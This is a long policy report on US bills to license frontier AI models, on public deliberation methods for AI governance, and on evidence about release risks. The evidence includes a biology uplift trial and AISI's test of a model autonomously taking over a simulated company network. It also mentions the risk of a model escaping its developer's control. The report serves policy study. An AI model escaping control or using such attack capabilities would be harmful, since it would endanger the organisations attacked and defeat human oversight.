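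Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. That list omits chemical weapons, which the American AI Security Act includes. Requiring the risk to be imminent also makes it harder to block a release, because a criminal might not use a published model until months after downloading it.

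Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes licensing AI companies as well as their products. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, and a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Each charter would need reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

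| Proposal and status in early December 2026 | Trigger | Tester | Power to block | If the government doesn't decide | Role for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, announced for introduction on 3 December | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Yes: release needs approval | The developer has to wait | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Use inside the company, or release | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes: the Commerce Secretary decides | Unclear: tests come first, but the Secretary has a power to block rather than a duty to approve | None reported |
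| Revised FRONTIER Act, without its original Republican co-leader | Development of frontier models | Independent verification organisations | Yes, for dangerous models | Probably release, because the bill requires no approval | Sponsors invited comments on the June draft |
| American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November | First release, or deployment after substantial changes | NSA | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release | Probably comments on the Commerce Department's regulations |
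| Anthropic's draft, not introduced | Periodic evaluation of a laboratory and its models | Registered evaluators, whom the laboratory may pay | Only for imminent risks above the set level of harm | Probably release | None reported |
| Jayapal's charter framework, not introduced | Operating as an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Government testing facilities | Yes, for companies and systems | The company has to wait | Union and public-interest seats on company boards |

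Members of Congress have proposed many narrower measures. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's bill for a framework to test frontier models before deployment. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a way of shutting down their most powerful systems. This requirement would help officials withdraw a licence, but only from a system the developer still controls. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, covered in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, calls for independent audits before release and for continuous testing by government and outside experts. In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe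 models* (Stan, 2026).

### Prospects in Congress

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, a month before the current Congress ends. Any bill Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

The original FRONTIER Act shows how slowly such bills move. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte began with a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills to speed it up. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, and in September Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing.

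Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republican votes, and the president could still veto the bill. President Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no consensus yet on the core of a law. But Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" because states have put pressure on Congress to act.

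### One model under two bills

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force and a developer gives the NSA a new model on 1 March. The model is very good at finding flaws in the software that controls water pumps, and the reviewers can't agree on whether its safeguards will stop attackers from using that skill.

1. On 1 March the developer hands over access to the model, with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
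2. On 31 March the first 30 days run out, and the NSA takes the 30-day extension that the bill allows.
3. On 30 April the extension runs out. If the NSA has finished and recommended stronger safeguards, the developer generally has to adopt them before release. If the NSA has not finished, the developer may release the model.

Under the MONITOR Act, an independent organisation would test the same model. If the regulator had not approved it by 30 April, the developer could not release it then, or in July if it was still unapproved. American courts can usually order an agency to stop delaying a decision, but the regulator could then refuse approval.

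A rule that lets developers release a model after 60 days if reviewers haven't finished would probably benefit mostly doubtful cases, because obviously harmless models take little time to clear. Developers could also gain from answering questions slowly, unless the 60 days excluded time officials spent waiting for information.

The approval rule has the opposite fault, because it gives officials little reason to hurry. They are blamed for a dangerous model they approved but seldom for a useful one they delayed. Even the faster bill could impose long waits. If a developer made a substantial change every two months and each review took 30 to 60 days, it would have a version under review at least half the time.

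A better rule would depend on whether the release could be undone. If the reviewers ran out of time, the developer could offer the model on its own servers to vetted users, and officials could still order it withdrawn. Publishing the weights would need explicit approval, however long that took.

### Capture by large firms

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

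When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump asked when industry leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stigler's work suggests that industry leaders request rules they expect their companies to survive.

However, the airline board could refuse an applicant because existing airlines already served the route. Established firms have fewer grounds to object to a newcomer when the regulator may consider only safety. Jayapal's framework would be easier to abuse, because Congress would decide whether each of the largest companies could operate, and a company's rivals could lobby members.

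Anthropic's draft lets laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Like California's auditors, the evaluators still have an incentive to please the companies that might hire them again. The SAFE AI Act largely avoids this problem by using government staff.

But those staff may also become too deferential to the companies if they work inside them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners, some of whom worked inside the banks, had been too deferential. Moving AI evaluators between companies every year or so would reduce this risk, though they would have to learn a new company's systems each time.

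Schiff replies in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* that voluntary safeguards are worse. A company that spends longer on safety can lose customers to one that doesn't, so even well-meaning firms have a reason to skimp on it. A partly captured agency might still refuse some releases, which no one outside the company can do under a voluntary scheme. But a captured agency's rules would be worse than none if they shut out safer competitors while approving established firms with little scrutiny.

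### Barriers for small developers

To protect small firms, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act reserved its heaviest duties for developers that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Those criteria would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Under the bill that followed, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would carry the lightest duties.

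Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and hardly any customers could train a frontier model and still fall below a revenue threshold. A threshold based on computation would cover that laboratory, but regulators would need to lower it as training methods improve. A threshold based on what the model can do would be the most accurate, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether it needs a licence.

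Jayapal's framework poses the greatest risk to small firms. It would require every AI company to hold a charter but does not define "AI company", so a three-person firm that adapts an open-weight model for dentists might need one. Smaller companies would apply to a different authority, but they would not be exempt.

Matt Schruers, the head of the technology trade association, told Keith's panel that inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of states where it becomes too difficult to comply. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER Acts would not solve that problem. They let states add stronger rules, so a firm with federal approval could still face a separate audit in Illinois.

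A reviewer of an open-weight model has to assume that users will remove its safeguards, so the developer would have to show that the model was safe without them. This may be easy for a small model but impossible for a very capable one, in which case the licence would amount to a ban on publishing it. Whether such a ban is justified depends on how dangerous the model is, but Congress should decide on it openly rather than let it follow from a testing rule.

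### Agencies without expertise

The Commerce Department already tests some models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, about 0.07 per cent of what Meta may spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. The centre has to compete with Meta for the same engineers, but it doesn't need to match Meta's budget because testing a model costs far less than training one.

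Gottheimer proposes using an agency that already has specialists, the NSA. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. His argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, where the NSA has long experience, but less so for biology, where it would need help from other parts of government.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It uses software flaws for spying and has sometimes kept them secret instead of telling the manufacturer. In 2017 criminals used a tool stolen from the agency in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA would like a powerful hacking model for itself, so it may not be the best judge of how to protect the public from one.

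The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would draw on expertise outside government, which should let testing expand faster, but officials would still need to know enough to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. They would need to know less under the FRONTIER Act because it has no binding safety standards, but its evaluators would therefore have no federal standard to hold a developer to. Cantwell's combination of government and independent testing is probably safer than either alone, because each group could catch the other's mistakes.

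An agency with enough money can build expertise over time. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Jayapal would fund her authority similarly, through charter fees. But an agency may come to see the companies that pay for it as its customers.

### Models that stay inside the company

The MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act apply only when a model is released, so they don't cover anything a developer does beforehand. Neither act's review would have come in time to prevent the break-ins of July 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing their models.

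Such a law could even widen the gap in access between the companies and the public. While officials examined a model, its developer could keep using it to write code and design the next one. If approval was slow, the developer might decide the model was worth more as an internal tool than as a product, and never submit it.

The SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. Hashim and colleagues add that CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately. The bill would have to define internal use carefully, or a company could describe months of useful work as testing.

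Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would start oversight even earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline for a law that he published on 30 November. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The proposal goes well beyond the draft his company was circulating in October. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that slower development was not enough.

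A waiting period is easier to check than a safety standard because inspectors need only establish when the developer finished the model and how the developer used it afterward. They would need access to the company's internal records, but the evaluators OpenAI admitted in November could not read its internal messages.

### Who sets the acceptable risk

Jayapal's framework gives outsiders the most visible role. A union representative and a public-interest advocate would sit on each company's board, but the other directors could outvote them, an arrangement Sherry Arnstein would have called placation. Elected representatives would have more power, since Congress would approve the largest companies' charters.

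The other proposals rely mostly on officials and professional evaluators. US agencies normally have to publish draft regulations and consider comments from anyone, so people could argue about which models the American AI Security Act should cover. But they would have little chance to argue about a particular model, because the NSA's evidence would often be secret.

Robert Dahl argued that decisions about nuclear weapons take moral judgement as well as technical skill. The same is true of deciding how much risk a safety standard should allow. The SAFE AI Act would leave that judgement to the officials who write its standards.

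## Whether public deliberation can be informed, timely and acted on

Before officials write a safety standard for AI, they could ask members of the public how much risk it should allow. An opinion poll would be quick, but it records what people think before they have studied the issue. Public deliberation gives them information and time to discuss the question first. Organisers have tried three main methods on AI: citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and online voting with a program called Polis.

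### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly usually has four steps:

1. Organisers send out thousands of invitations at random. They draw the members by lot from the people who volunteer, within quotas that make the group resemble the population.
2. Members hear from experts and question them.
3. They discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a facilitator who stops a few people from dominating.
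4. They draft recommendations together, vote on them and deliver them to the body that called the assembly.

*Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the quotas with a 100-person panel for Wisconsin. The panel might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and 30 to 36 of the 100 members might also need to have a college degree.

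EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend all four days. These volunteers were more likely than respondents as a whole to have a university education, and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers chose the final 40 by a weighted lottery, which reduced some of these gaps but could not correct for traits they had not asked about.

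The members spent the first day on an introduction to AI and a discussion with two members of parliament. On the second day they questioned experts and identified eight groups of issues, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals and watched on a large screen as the organisers edited the wording. The 20 final proposals include a federal AI office, an independent body to audit AI practices, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

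None of the proposals concerned who may use the most capable models. The members wanted wider access to AI, mainly meaning public education and training. They also asked for long-term funding for AI research at Swiss universities, including EPFL, whose AI centre had organised the assembly and provided the professor who gave the introduction. The members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so few can have felt manipulated. But people can't easily notice when an argument has been left out. Letting a critic of the organiser choose half the speakers would be a better safeguard than asking the members about neutrality afterwards.

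Forty people are also too few to show what the whole population would decide after the same four days. Even with a random sample, the margin of error on a close vote would be about 15 percentage points. An assembly is therefore better at working out proposals than at measuring support for them.

Other assemblies have covered AI in one field or as one topic among several. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports on a jury of 24 people who considered AI in healthcare from September to December 2024 and called for strong legislation. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a European Union panel of about 150 people, which finished in November 2026 with 23 recommendations on democratic life, technology and social cohesion.

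### Opinions before and after discussion

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988 to find out what the public would think if it had good information. It works like this:

1. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire.
2. They read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small moderated groups and put questions to experts who disagree with each other.
3. They answer the same questionnaire again, in private.
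4. The organisers compare the two sets of answers. Ideally, they also question a control group that did not deliberate, because events in the news could have changed people's minds in the meantime.

Participants don't have to agree on anything, so they aren't under pressure to accept a joint text. Samples can also be large enough to estimate opinion.

In October 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should treat their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) found in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that the views of AI users and non-users were more similar afterwards. Among 393 American participants, the share who saw AI's impact as positive rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent (*Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*), a net change of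 about 18 people.

The Swiss assembly's members also left with a more favourable opinion of AI. Learning about a technology may simply make it less frightening, but in both cases the organiser develops AI, so the finding would be more convincing if an organiser with no stake in AI replicated it.

Meta published the results in April 2024 and promised another forum in more countries (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). That October it consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports broad support for personalised agents within limits. But one guiding question was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", so anyone who did not want such agents had to dispute the question first.

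A wider group of companies then adopted the method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal as participants in a forum on AI agents. The forum drew 503 people from the United States and India, according to *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026).

Bernard Reber, a philosopher who helps direct a research project on AI and citizen participation, argues in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (Reber, 2025) that deliberative polls are only interactive surveys and give people no chance to build proposals together. This is a serious drawback when nobody has thought of a good rule yet, but it matters less when the options are already clear. For example, a developer could offer a hacking model to vetted firms,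 to all security researchers or to everyone. A deliberative poll could ask people to choose among these options before and after hearing the arguments, though Meta's forums dealt with how AI should behave instead.

### Voting with Polis

Polis lets thousands of people take part without meeting. Volunteers working with Taiwan's government used it in 2015 to discuss rules for the taxi service Uber. The process has four steps:

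1. Organisers post a few short statements as examples.
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and add statements for other people to vote on. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels.
3. The program places people on a map according to how they voted and divides them into groups with similar opinions.
4. It scores each statement by how well it did in every group.

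The score is called group-informed consensus. For each group *g*, let *A_g* be the number of people who agreed with the statement and *V_g* the number who voted on it. The program calculates a smoothed share agreeing in each group and multiplies these shares together:

score = ∏ (1 + *A_g*) / (2 + *V_g*)

Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes prevents a few votes from producing an extreme result. If only one member of a group has voted, and agreed, the group's share agreeing is 2/3 instead of 1.

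Suppose there are two groups, of 80 and 20 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 14 | 78 | 65/82 × 15/22 ≈ 0.54 |
| B | 80 | 6 | 86 | 81/82 × 7/22 ≈ 0.31 |

Statement B has more votes, but A has the higher score because most of the smaller group rejects B. If the program had put all 100 people in one group, B would have scored higher, by about 0.85 to 0.77. A minority therefore gets this protection only when the program identifies it as a group.

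*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) instead ranks statements by their lowest level of agreement in any group. If one statement has 75 per cent support in both groups and another has 70 per cent in one and 100 per cent in the other, this rule ranks the first higher, while multiplication ranks the second higher. Organisers who choose between the rules are making a political decision, though it looks technical, about whether strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in another.

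Both rules also favour statements that hardly anyone opposes. If one group wants developers to publish model weights and another wants to ban this, clear statements on either side will score badly, while "AI should benefit everyone" will score well. Polis could still reveal a compromise that both groups accept, such as early access for hospitals.

### A constitution from public votes

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis in 2023 to collect principles for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they could not use, which left 275. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

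This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. There were two opinion groups, so a statement with equal support in both needed about 85 per cent agreement in each to reach it. Statement A in the example above would have fallen well short.

The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions to a model and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

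The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. Public input therefore did not make this model noticeably worse, which answers one practical objection to public input.

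The exercise provides less evidence about informed judgement. Participants voted about 34 times each, without hearing from experts or holding discussions. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this screening had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues recommend more education and more time for deliberation where people know little about the technology.

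*C3AI* (2025) observes that nobody had yet investigated whether the model followed each principle. The constitution gave no guidance on resolving conflicts between principles, so the model had to resolve them itself.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises a different objection, that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring method partly addresses this, since a statement needed strong support in both groups, but a small minority scattered across the two groups could still have lost every vote. The organisers could not check how people of different races were represented, because the survey company they hired did not track race for them.

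Anthropic has shown that it can train a model on public principles, but it relied on an internal team for Claude's 2026 constitution.

### OpenAI's grants and an AI mediator

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with public participation in setting rules for AI. The company said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, a paper from the programme, describes trials in which Americans helped write guidelines for how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each trial took about two weeks and cost around $10,000, and overall support for the guidelines was between 75 and 81 per cent.

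In January 2024 OpenAI formed a team to build on the ten projects. After its August 2025 consultation, the company again decided which suggestions to adopt.

Google DeepMind used AI in a different role, as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine" in *Science* in 2024, naming it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. They tested it on small groups in Britain:

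1. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used these predictions to choose a statement.
3. The group criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were other participants, so trained facilitators might have done better. The system also did not check facts or bring in experts, so a group could agree on a statement that was wrong.

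### AI agents as stand-ins

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write opinions and criticise drafts. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could do more of the talking. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their November 2026 study, 746 Americans took part in three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities:

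| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An AI agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a debate with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | One AI system interviewed the person and wrote the policy by itself | 6.1 |

The researchers report that pluralistic agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The first figure matches a questionnaire given after each process. When participants rated all three processes side by side, as in the table, the agents closed only a little over half the satisfaction gap.

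The comparison also leaves out ordinary human discussion. In direct discussion, each participant talked with four AI agents playing invented people. Participants split evenly on whether they would rather be represented by an agent or talk with other humans, but they had to guess what talking with humans would be like because the study did not include it.

Before this, Anthis and colleagues had run 5,947 debates in which agents represented only invented people. An agent had more influence on the final budget if it spoke later or if its instructions told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific amounts. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models tested.

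Organisers could set equal word limits and vary the speaking order, but deciding which model should represent people is harder. If people choose their own, some get a more persuasive representative than others. If everyone uses the same model, its developer gains influence over every speaker, possibly in a debate about how to regulate that developer. Four-fifths of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

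Simulating people who don't exist can help organisers test a procedure and at best predicts what the public would say, but it isn't participation, because no one takes part. Someone who briefs an agent does participate to some extent, much like a client who instructs a lawyer. She should be able to read what the agent said for her, correct it and dismiss the agent. Even then, she misses one benefit of deliberating, the chance to be persuaded. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents spoke for them and 15.4 points when they spoke for themselves.

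Anthis and colleagues suggest using agents when governments or companies cannot share information with the public. An agent could study the secret test results of a hacking model and argue for a citizen's priorities. But the citizen could not see the evidence, so she could not tell whether the agent had represented her well. She would have to trust the agent as well as the officials.

The researchers recommend using agents to extend human input without replacing it. In a chapter summarised by Pournaras and colleagues, De Liddo and colleagues propose a more modest role, in which AI tracks arguments, evidence and unresolved disagreements while people decide. That would make a long assembly easier to follow without raising doubts about who had spoken.

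### Whether anyone acts on the results

None of these exercises bound a developer or a government to a decision about who may use a model. The companies kept the final decision, and the European Commission said only that its panel's proposals would inform its work. In Ireland, a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, as one of 85 recommendations, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in June that the committee had asked for one again in its second report.

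Governments have also invited written comments on AI, which is quicker than deliberation but attracts mostly people who already follow the subject. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three such consultations:

| Country and subject | Time for comments | Submissions | What the government did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, open-weight models | About five weeks in early 2024 | 326 | Published a report in July 2024 without showing how comments had affected it |
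| Colombia, plan for adopting AI | Nine days in early 2024 | 73 | Published the final plan six days later, with the same structure as the draft |
| Australia, responsible AI | About two months in 2023 | 510 | Replied five months later and set up a temporary expert group |

They conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, since by their own account it matched public concerns to particular measures and created the expert group in response to submissions. Their criticism of Colombia is easier to accept, because six days is very little time to consider comments and revise a national plan.

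The American case is the most relevant to access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions about open-weight models. About three-quarters of the comments came from individuals, and the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open-source AI. The agency's report advised against restricting open weights for now, so many of these people got what they wanted. But nobody outside the agency can tell whether the comments persuaded officials or only matched what they already thought. The agency could have settled this by listing the main suggestions, its decision on each and the reason.

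Governments can make stronger commitments in advance to act on public deliberation. In 2004 British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens and a chairman to design a new voting system, and promised to put any proposal to a referendum. The proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote in 2005, just short of the 60 per cent it needed, but the promise had kept the government from quietly ignoring it.

A company can also promise to follow a public vote, though the terms matter. From 2009 Facebook, as Meta was then called, treated user votes on its policies as binding if 30 per cent of users took part. In 2012 roughly 670,000 people voted, most of them against the company's proposed changes. Turnout was below 1 per cent, so Facebook made the changes, which included abolishing the votes. An AI developer that offered a binding vote on publishing a model could make it just as ineffective by requiring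 a turnout nobody could reach.

A law could avoid this by requiring a regulator to consult an assembly before allowing a developer to publish the weights of a very capable model, and to publicly explain any decision to reject the assembly's advice. The regulator would still decide, but would have to do so before anybody could download the model.

### Months to deliberate, weeks between models

The European panel took three months. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2. An assembly that began by examining one of these models would have reported after several newer ones were available.

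Laws can also change during a deliberation. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI act, with 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. Legislators replaced the act seven months later.

Preparation takes up much of an assembly's time. The Swiss members met for four days, but their report appeared about three months after the first meeting, and the organisers had spent several weeks recruiting them. Assos and colleagues note that months often pass between choosing a panel and convening it. Online methods avoid much of this delay, and *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) argues that AI can help governments and companies consult far more people. But the fastest trials leave participants little time to learn. Two weeks may be enough to ask people how a chatbot should answer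 medical questions, but it is very little time for them to judge whether a model makes a biological attack more likely.

A standing panel could save time without shortening the discussion. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community set up a permanent council of 24 citizens, who are drawn by lot and serve for 18 months. The council chooses topics and calls larger assemblies, whose members are also drawn by lot. The parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects.

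A similar panel on AI could recruit and train its members before a difficult case arose. The NSA's 30- to 60-day review under the American AI Security Act would leave enough time for a trained panel to meet on two weekends and advise on whether the remaining risk was acceptable. To do this properly, the panel would need some of the agency's secret evidence. Security vetting would take time and exclude some members, making the panel less representative. Companies would also know whom to lobby, because the same people would advise on several cases.

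Longer terms of service would probably make it harder to keep a group balanced. Assos and colleagues examined 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education were especially likely to drop out. Pay and childcare would help. Organisers can also recruit alternates in advance who match the members most likely to leave.

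A panel would not need to examine every release. Some questions, such as how much extra danger would justify keeping a model's weights private, change much more slowly than the models do. A full assembly could spend several months settling these in advance, and a standing panel could then handle the cases the assembly had not foreseen.

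## What restriction prevents, and for how long

An assembly deciding how long a developer should keep a model's weights private would need to know what the delay achieves. While the restriction lasts, attackers have to work without the model, and defenders can make repairs that will still protect people after it ends. Both benefits depend on the model's marginal risk and on how soon someone else develops a model that matches it.

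### Novices in a laboratory

For biology, the largest public experiment is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Staff taught both groups safety rules but no laboratory techniques.

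The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three.

AI did not turn novices into virologists, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

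The partial results suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

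These results do not measure real-world harm. The participants did not want to hurt anybody, and they did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials, which may be the hardest part for a real attacker. The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist can recognise a model's mistakes and may gain more from using it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

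The trial is therefore fair evidence that publishing a model from mid-2025 would have added little to what a novice could do, but poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which no public trial of this size seems to have tested.

### A simulated attack on a company

Cyberattack skills are easier to test because a model can attempt the whole attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

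In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported that it had also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

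Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because it had no staff watching it and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

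The test also doesn't measure how many people would use the model for such attacks. Evidence from real attacks has started to appear. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes findings that Google published in November. Some attackers had handed entire phases of a break-in to AI agents, and at least one had fully automated turning a new security patch into an attack. To tell whether a restriction would have prevented such an attack, investigators would need to know which model the attackers used and whether a weaker one would have been enough.

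### How soon open-weight models catch up

A restriction becomes much less effective once anyone can download a model with a similar capability. The time this takes is the open-weight lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag for general capability in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap was six months.

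Epoch thinks both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and Epoch cannot score companies' best closed models when the companies have not released them.

Hacking skill may spread at a different speed from general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated network attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

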